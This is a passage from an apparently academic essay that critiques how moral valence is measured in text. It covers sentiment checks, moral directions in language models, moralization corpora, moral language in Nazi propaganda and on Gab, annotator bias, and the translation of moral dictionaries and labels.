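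To see whether the moral scenarios were simply more negative, they scored all 1,325 scenarios with VADER.

| Scenarios | Average sentiment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Fairness | +0.04 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty | +0.21 | 0.31 |
| Authority | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Sanctity | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Social norms | +0.01 | 0.13 |

The averages don't lean in one direction, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the moral directions probably don't all reflect a single negative one. That seems right, at least as measured by VADER. But the last column shows that sentiment varied much more among the moral scenarios than among the ones about social norms, so the moral scenarios contained more strongly positive and strongly negative language. A model could separate the two groups partly by how emotional they are, which is the same problem that neutral seed words cause.

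VADER also scores the wording of a scenario, not how bad the event would be. A scenario about loyalty may mention friends, teams and celebrations and still describe a betrayal. Asking people to rate how unpleasant each scenario is would have been a stronger check.

### A single direction for every kind of good

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, came closer to comparing cruelty with cancer. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, making one better than the other by some standard. The table summarizes some of the pairs.

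| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | comforting a child who is crying | mocking the child |
| Prudence | inspecting a tent before going camping | forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | greeting the host of a party | avoiding the host |
| None, about a thing | a harvest after steady rain | a harvest after a drought |
| None, about a person | winning a raffle | losing a raffle |

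Other pairs concerned good taste or good evidence. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated most of the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 on which the raters largely agreed. Language models checked the pairs about luck instead. The researchers then added "is" or "is morally" to each phrase, gave it to 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and recorded how likely each model was to continue with favourable words such as "good" rather than unfavourable ones such as "wrong".

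Liga and colleagues built a direction from the non-moral standards alone, such as those for tents and party manners, by subtracting the average hidden state for the worse versions from the average for the better ones. Adding this direction to the hidden state made all 14 models judge everything more favourably, including moral and immoral acts and good and bad harvests. They also computed a direction from the moral pairs alone. Its cosine with the non-moral direction was between 0.72 and 0.94, or an angle of 20 to 44 degrees, whereas two unrelated directions in such a large space would be almost at right angles. A researcher with only moral examples would have found much the same direction and might have called it the moral direction.

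An important limitation of this result is that each phrase in the prompts came after two sentences about pleasantness, which said that a sunny day at the beach is good and a flat tire on the highway is bad. These sentences may have led the models to judge everything by a single standard. The tests of the shared direction used them, but some of the other findings don't depend on them.

Liga and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention heads, the components of a model that bring in information from earlier words. In each model they picked the ten heads that had seemed most specific to moral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads contributed as large a share of the moral judgments as of the other judgments about conduct. Their share was just as large for judgments about winning or losing a raffle when the prompt left out the word "morally". When the prompt included it, their share was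 somewhat smaller for the raffle pairs than for judged conduct.

The heads seemed specific to morality because the original comparison was with neutral prompts. In one small Llama model, 442 of 512 heads responded differently to moral prompts than to neutral ones. A head's average effect was 2.25 times as large on moral prompts as on neutral ones, but only 1.03 times as large as on non-moral judgments in the same wording. Comparison with neutral examples can make a measure look specific to morality when it isn't, and this warning also applies to dictionaries and embeddings that use such examples.

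### What the models represent separately

The models did represent the difference between moral and other standards. After a few examples of how to complete "is a matter of", they chose the same standard as the annotators for 81% to 92% of the pairs, compared with 20% for guessing. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed the direction linked to moral words from the hidden state. This weakened the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and in seven of the eight it affected the other pairs less or not at all. Moral category therefore has a small effect on the verdict.

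The cleanest comparison keeps the harm the same and changes only who suffers it. For example, driving off without fastening your own seatbelt is imprudent, while driving off without fastening your child's also wrongs someone else. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral version in 90% of 23 such cases, so it can't have relied only on words about cars or injuries. The models' verdicts differed less consistently. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, they separated good from bad conduct more strongly when another person bore the consequences, and no combination showed a weaker separation.

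These results suggest that the models encode something like a general distinction between good and bad, and separately encode whether a matter is moral. Neither is moral valence on its own, but a program could combine them by first checking whether a text involves morality and then whether it is favourable. The first step would exclude "cancer" and "dessert", and the second would mark "cruelty" as negative and "kindness" as positive. Xie and colleagues' first two tiers already work this way, though their choice of neutral words makes the first step unreliable.

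Such a program could still misjudge a text when morality and pleasantness conflict, as in a cheerful story about a successful swindler. The models in these studies might judge the swindler correctly, since they read whole sentences, but nobody has established that from the experiment's pairs. In nearly all the moral pairs, the worse act is also the one most people would find more unpleasant.

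## Whose approval does a score record?

Even a score that perfectly separated moral judgment from pleasantness wouldn't show whose judgment it was. A writer may be quoting someone else. A few people may have written most of the texts, and the researchers and annotators who decide what counts as moral have their own moral views.

### Using a moral word without agreeing with it

All these sentences contain "traitor", which the MFD lists as a vice of loyalty.

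| Sentence | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| The minister is a traitor. | condemns him |
| The opposition called the minister a traitor. | reports an accusation |
| The minister is no traitor. | defends him |
| Yes, what a traitor, he once ate French cheese. | mocks his accusers |
| Is the minister a traitor? | leaves the matter open |

Only the first writer condemns the minister, but a word count treats all five sentences alike. The same problem affects programs that remove harmful language, because people who object to an insult often repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) treats distinguishing use from mention as a separate task. It adds that even someone who uses a statement isn't always committed to its truth. A program that recognised every quotation would therefore still have to work out what the writer believes.

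### Why a moral word isn't enough

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) defines a moralizing passage as one that uses a moral value to support a demand. The demand can be implicit. For example, someone who complains that women earn less than men despite a constitutional right to equality is demanding equal pay. A report that researchers collected data on child poverty doesn't qualify, because it contains a moral term but no demand.

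The researchers compiled a list of about 3,000 German words that can signal morality, such as "freedom" and "guilt". They collected 11,503 short passages that each contained at least one of them, from seven kinds of text. Two annotators decided independently whether each passage moralized, and an expert settled their disagreements. For the moralizing passages, other annotators marked the values, the demand, who makes it, who should act, and who would gain or lose.

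Only 21.2% of the passages were labelled as moralizing, from 5.5% in non-fiction books to 36.1% in parliamentary debates. The true figure is probably higher. Three experts reread the test passages that had been labelled as non-moralizing and found many more that moralized, which raised the share in the test set to 44.7%, compared with about 18% in the rest. The first two annotators had agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71, but that did not rule out their missing the same passages.

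This standard is also stricter than moral valence requires, because a writer can condemn something without demanding anything. Becker and colleagues give an example of moral vocabulary in a neutral context from a history book, but the passage plainly blames politicians for starting a world war with "breathtaking recklessness". The 21.2% is therefore not the share of passages in which the writer takes a moral position.

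The researchers gave the same task to five language models, which newer ones have since overtaken, using seven different prompts for each. The best F1 score, averaged over moralizing and non-moralizing passages, was about 0.78. With only a minimal instruction, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.63, so they depended heavily on a detailed definition.

The models also depended on surface cues. On 150 passages, they raised 729 false alarms across all the prompts and missed 85 moralizations. One common cause of false alarms was a word such as "duty" or "responsibility" in a description or quotation. People also differed, with student assistants labeling 23% to 24% of these passages as moralizing and more experienced project members labeling 38% on average. The models labeled 59%. Some of that gap comes from how people understand "moralizing", and Becker and colleagues classify many of the false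 alarms as borderline cases.

### Moral words in the service of hatred

A writer may sincerely endorse a moral word and still serve a terrible cause. In *The (moral) language of hate*, Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues (2023) looked for moral language in Nazi propaganda, in slurs, and on a far-right social network.

For the first study, they used English translations of 264 Nazi speeches and articles from 1933 to 1945, along with Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. They picked out sentences that mentioned Germans or Jews but not both, and used DDR to measure how close each sentence was to the MFD's words for each foundation. The table shows the average score for sentences about Germans minus the average for sentences about Jews, in standard deviations.

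| Foundation | Difference |
|---|---|
| Authority | +0.25 |
| Care | +0.23 |
| Fairness | +0.21 |
| Loyalty | +0.16 |
| Sanctity | −0.11 |

Sentences about Jews scored higher only on the sanctity foundation, which fits the propagandists' talk of disease and contamination. Kennedy and colleagues later call sanctity "by far the strongest predictor" of hateful rhetoric in these texts, but the differences are small on all five foundations, and smallest on sanctity.

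The Nazi texts as a whole scored higher on every foundation than Wikipedia articles on related topics. Someone who took moral vocabulary as a sign of good values would rank the propaganda above the encyclopedia. In one of the highest-scoring sentences for fairness, the speaker claims that order and justice increase wherever "Aryan peoples" rule. He approves of justice, but a reader can't tell from the word alone what he means by it.

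The scores also combine virtue and vice words, so they measure moral relevance rather than approval. Some of the highest-scoring sentences seem to express views that the speakers rejected. One calls for legal guarantees against anti-Jewish discrimination, and another says that Jews "have never done us any harm". In Nazi propaganda, these are presumably the words of opponents whom the speaker is about to attack, but DDR counts them as part of the Nazis' own moral language.

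The second study covered slurs in 25 languages. The researchers had professionals translate four seed words for each moral vice, then measured how close slurs from lists of discriminatory terms were to those words in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and other web pages. Overall, the slurs were closest to the words for betrayal. (One sentence in the results has sanctity instead, but the rest of the article has loyalty, the opposite of betrayal.) The pattern varied a great deal between languages, holding for Arabic, English and Russian, for example, but not for Hindi, Japanese or Korean.

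Ethnic slurs may be close to words for betrayal in the embeddings because both occur in writing about nations and their enemies, not because people who use slurs see their targets as traitors. When the researchers compared the slurs with 48 ordinary categories of words, betrayal was closer to the slurs than most, but not significantly closer than anger. The embeddings also reflect text by everyone who wrote about slurs, including people who condemned them.

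The third study used Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Annotators labelled 27,655 posts for moral vices and for two kinds of hateful rhetoric: attacks on a group's dignity and calls for violence. Classifiers trained on these labels then labelled several million more. Posts containing the vice of sanctity had 14 times the odds of attacking a group's dignity. The probability increased by a smaller factor. For a typical user, the fitted model puts it at about 3% for a post with no moral vice and about 33% for a post with only this one.

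Some of this link is a matter of definition, because a post that calls a group of people filth will get both labels for the same words. The strongest link, between calls for violence and the vice of care, has the same explanation, as Kennedy and colleagues partly acknowledge. We can also learn little about a writer from a vice label, since Trager and colleagues gave the label "harm" to a tweet that opposed harm, while on Gab the same kind of label goes to people who want others to suffer.

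### Who wrote the corpus?

An embedding pools everyone's uses of a word, with no record of who wrote them. If s(*g*) is the share of a word's uses that come from group *g*, then the share of its uses with some other word nearby is

pooled share = Σ s(*g*) × share in the writing of group *g*

Suppose employers write 95% of the sentences that contain "servant" and put "insolent" nearby in 10% of them, while servants write the other 5% and never do. "Insolent" then appears near "servant" in 9.5% of all these sentences. The figure would be 5% if the two groups' writing counted equally, and lower still if each person counted equally, assuming servants outnumber employers. A vector learned from these sentences will mostly reflect the employers' view of servants, though it isn't literally an average of the contexts.

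The numbers can be very unequal even where anyone can write. These figures for Gab come from Kennedy and colleagues' counts for the accounts they kept and excluded.

| Posts per account | Accounts | Share of accounts | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 145,183 | 69% | 2% |
| 10 to 500 | 59,544 | 28% | 18% |
| More than 500 | 6,714 | 3% | 80% |

An embedding trained on all these posts would learn mostly from 3% of the accounts, some of them probably automated. Kennedy and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by using only the middle row and letting the model's estimates vary between users. Reassuringly, raising the limit to 5,000 posts made no notable difference to their result. Few studies of embeddings report such a check, and Google's public book data don't allow one.

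Fewer people have published books than have posted on social media. Few enslaved people could publish anything, and several American states made it a crime to teach them to read. The early scores for "slavery" are therefore at best evidence about people who published books, and provide almost no evidence about the views of enslaved people, who had the most direct knowledge of slavery.

In the German passages they studied, Becker and colleagues found that individuals typically make the demands, institutions are supposed to act, and social groups stand to benefit. In an embedding, a group's name can therefore lie close to words for care and fairness because advocates wrote about the group that way, even if its members wanted something else.

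Researchers can correct for unequal amounts of writing by limiting how much each author contributes, or by training a separate embedding for each group. They can also use letters, court testimony and recorded interviews to include people who never published. But giving more weight to a group's writing only works if some of it survives, and if only a few authors' work survives, those authors may not be typical of the group.

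### Whose judgment is in the labels?

Annotators have their own labeling habits. *Learning Moral Diversity* tested how regular these habits are by predicting each label given by the Twitter corpus's 23 annotators. A classifier given only the tweet reached an average F1 of 62.6 out of 100. Adding each annotator's general tendency to choose virtue, vice or neither raised this to 66.8, and a fuller model of each annotator raised it to 72.8. The gain was largest for sanctity, which rose from 56.3 to 72.9.

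A good part of the disagreement is therefore systematic, but it doesn't necessarily come from differences in the annotators' moral values. One person may apply labels more freely than another. Groups of annotators also worked on different tweets, so knowing who labelled a tweet may help the program predict its topic.

More direct evidence comes from *Just a strange pic* (2025), in which people rated the safety of AI-generated pictures and left comments. Comments that expressed care, equality or sanctity went with higher ratings of harm. This suggests that people's values affect what they call harmful, but the judgment could also shape the comment, since someone who has already decided that a picture is harmful will probably explain the rating in moral terms. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure people's values before they rate the pictures.

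Some projects measure annotators' moral views. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language, sorted annotators into six groups by their answers to a moral questionnaire. The group that endorsed nearly everything came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, while the group that endorsed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere. *That is Unacceptable* found no significant relationship between annotators' moral profiles and their gender, age or role in the debate. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women may therefore do little to balance the moral views behind a set of labels, but recruiting from several regions might help.

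Many projects have too few annotators to balance the group on any trait. Trager and colleagues surveyed their five annotators, all graduate students, about traits that might bias their labels, which is more than most projects do. But with only one annotator each for Persian and Italian, it was impossible to tell whether a difference in sanctity labels came from the tweets or from the two students.

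Whose approval a score records also depends on the instructions annotators receive. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* told annotators to be consistent but not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of agreement. It then kept the five best performers, judged partly by how well they agreed with others, which may have removed some of the variety it wanted to protect. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) asked annotators to look for explicit signs of moral sentiment and avoid guessing at the author's intentions, because a statement can seem to be about sanctity if the reader imagines a conservative Christian wrote it. It also warns that training annotators to agree hides the subjectivity of the task without removing it. The Reddit instructions leave more room for annotators' own moral sense than the Weibo instructions, which keep them closer to what the text says.

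### An American word list in Japanese

The people who choose a dictionary's words also influence its scores, even in a language they don't speak. In *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2019) translated the original MFD. Their program expanded its stems into whole words and looked up every Japanese translation in an online dictionary, which gave 2,044 candidates. They kept the most common ones and removed those that were unrelated to morality or didn't translate back into English, which left 718 entries.

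A single Japanese word often corresponded to English words from different categories. *Mamoru* can translate both "protect" and "obey". Three native speakers judged that its core meaning belonged to care, so a sentence that uses it about obeying a rule now counts toward care instead of authority. *Kirei* is listed as a sanctity virtue because it means "clean", but it also means "pretty", so praise for a dress can count as sanctity virtue.

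Other entries carry over the American researchers' choices. The Japanese dictionary lists *kojin*, "individual", as a vice word for loyalty because the English dictionary lists "individual" that way. A Japanese speaker might agree, but the method gave nobody a chance to propose a moral word with no counterpart on the English list. Researchers can use the translation to measure how often Japanese writers use the moral vocabulary of an American theory, but not to learn which words those writers would have put on their own list.

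Matsuo and colleagues tested the dictionary on 386 Japanese participants, who read short explanations of the foundations and described situations that upheld or violated each one. For every foundation, words from the matching category were the most common, though the explanations may have suggested some of the vocabulary. The researchers also compared the descriptions with the participants' answers to the moral foundations questionnaire, and the table shows how strongly two counts correlated with those answers.

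| Foundation | All words written | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Authority | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Sanctity | 0.22 | 0.06 |

For every foundation, the length of people's answers predicted their moral concerns better than the moral words in them did. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that care and fairness may be more fundamental than the other three foundations, or that the questionnaire measures those three poorly in Japan. Either could be true, but neither explains why total word count was the better predictor.

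In *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used the two dictionaries to compare 364,053 English tweets with 321,290 Japanese ones, all collected by searching for words such as "moral" and "immoral". They conclude that Japanese users were relatively more concerned with fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and English users with care and authority.

The comparison depends on the word lists as much as on the users. Singh and colleagues scored each tweet by the share of its moral words that belonged to each foundation, without correcting for how many words the dictionary lists for each one. The Japanese dictionary has 182 entries for authority and only 75 for fairness, and authority was the most common foundation in the Japanese tweets and fairness the least. Matsuo and colleagues had divided by the size of each category in their own test. Without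 that correction, a foundation can look important in Japan because its English words have many Japanese translations.

The scores also combine virtues and vices, so they can't show what either group approved of. Singh and colleagues found that the English tweets were more often positive in tone, but they measured tone with VADER in English and a different tool in Japanese. We don't know whether a score above zero means the same thing in both tools.

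### Do moral labels survive translation?

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, translated the texts instead of the dictionary. He used the language model Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 posts from the Twitter and Reddit corpora into Polish, for about 200 dollars, and kept the annotators' labels from the English originals. He then trained the same kind of classifier on each version and compared the two classifiers' AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random post with a label above a random post without it.

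| Foundation | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.785 |
| Care | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| Fairness | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Loyalty | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Sanctity | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.766 | 0.765 |

The losses are small, so the Polish text still contains most of what the classifier needs to predict the labels. But the labels come from people who read the posts in English so, as Skórski acknowledges, the result doesn't show that Polish readers would label the posts the same way. The five-language study of MoralDirection had a similar limit, because it compared every language with the same human answers.

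Authority shows the largest loss, which Skórski attributes to real differences in how Polish people express authority. His data can't support this, because no Polish speaker wrote or labelled the posts. The simpler explanation is that the translations or the Polish embeddings lost some information about authority. He rightly suggests having native speakers label a sample.

Translation can also add an attitude. One Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to sleep with someone to break up a couple, and the Polish version used a much cruder verb for sex. A Polish reader might judge the writer more harshly because of the translator's word choice. A sample check found no problems in 94.6% of the translations, but Claude Sonnet both translated and checked them, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make.

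### When is community approval the right thing to measure?

A social scientist may reply that she wants to measure what a community approves of, not morality itself, so a score that records approval is what she needs. This is a good reply, and even Ayer could accept it, but it works only if the score records the approval of the community she is studying.

If a researcher wants to know how Gab's users portray immigrants, their posts are the right evidence, provided she limits the influence of the busiest accounts and reads a sample to see how often people quote views they reject. Her annotators should also know the site's slang. The result could then support a claim about Gab's users, even if their views are repellent, but not about Americans in general.

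Whether a set of texts is good evidence depends on the question. Leach and colleagues asked whether moral concern for groups such as paupers had grown. Books are reasonable evidence of concern among the people who wrote them, but they would be poor evidence of what paupers thought they deserved.

The reply is weakest when members of a community disagree. If half the writers praise obedience and half condemn it, a pooled score may fall near the middle, which matches neither half's attitude and is also where a word nobody cares about would fall. A researcher who knows who wrote each text can score the two groups separately, but she can't tell from a pooled embedding that there were two groups.
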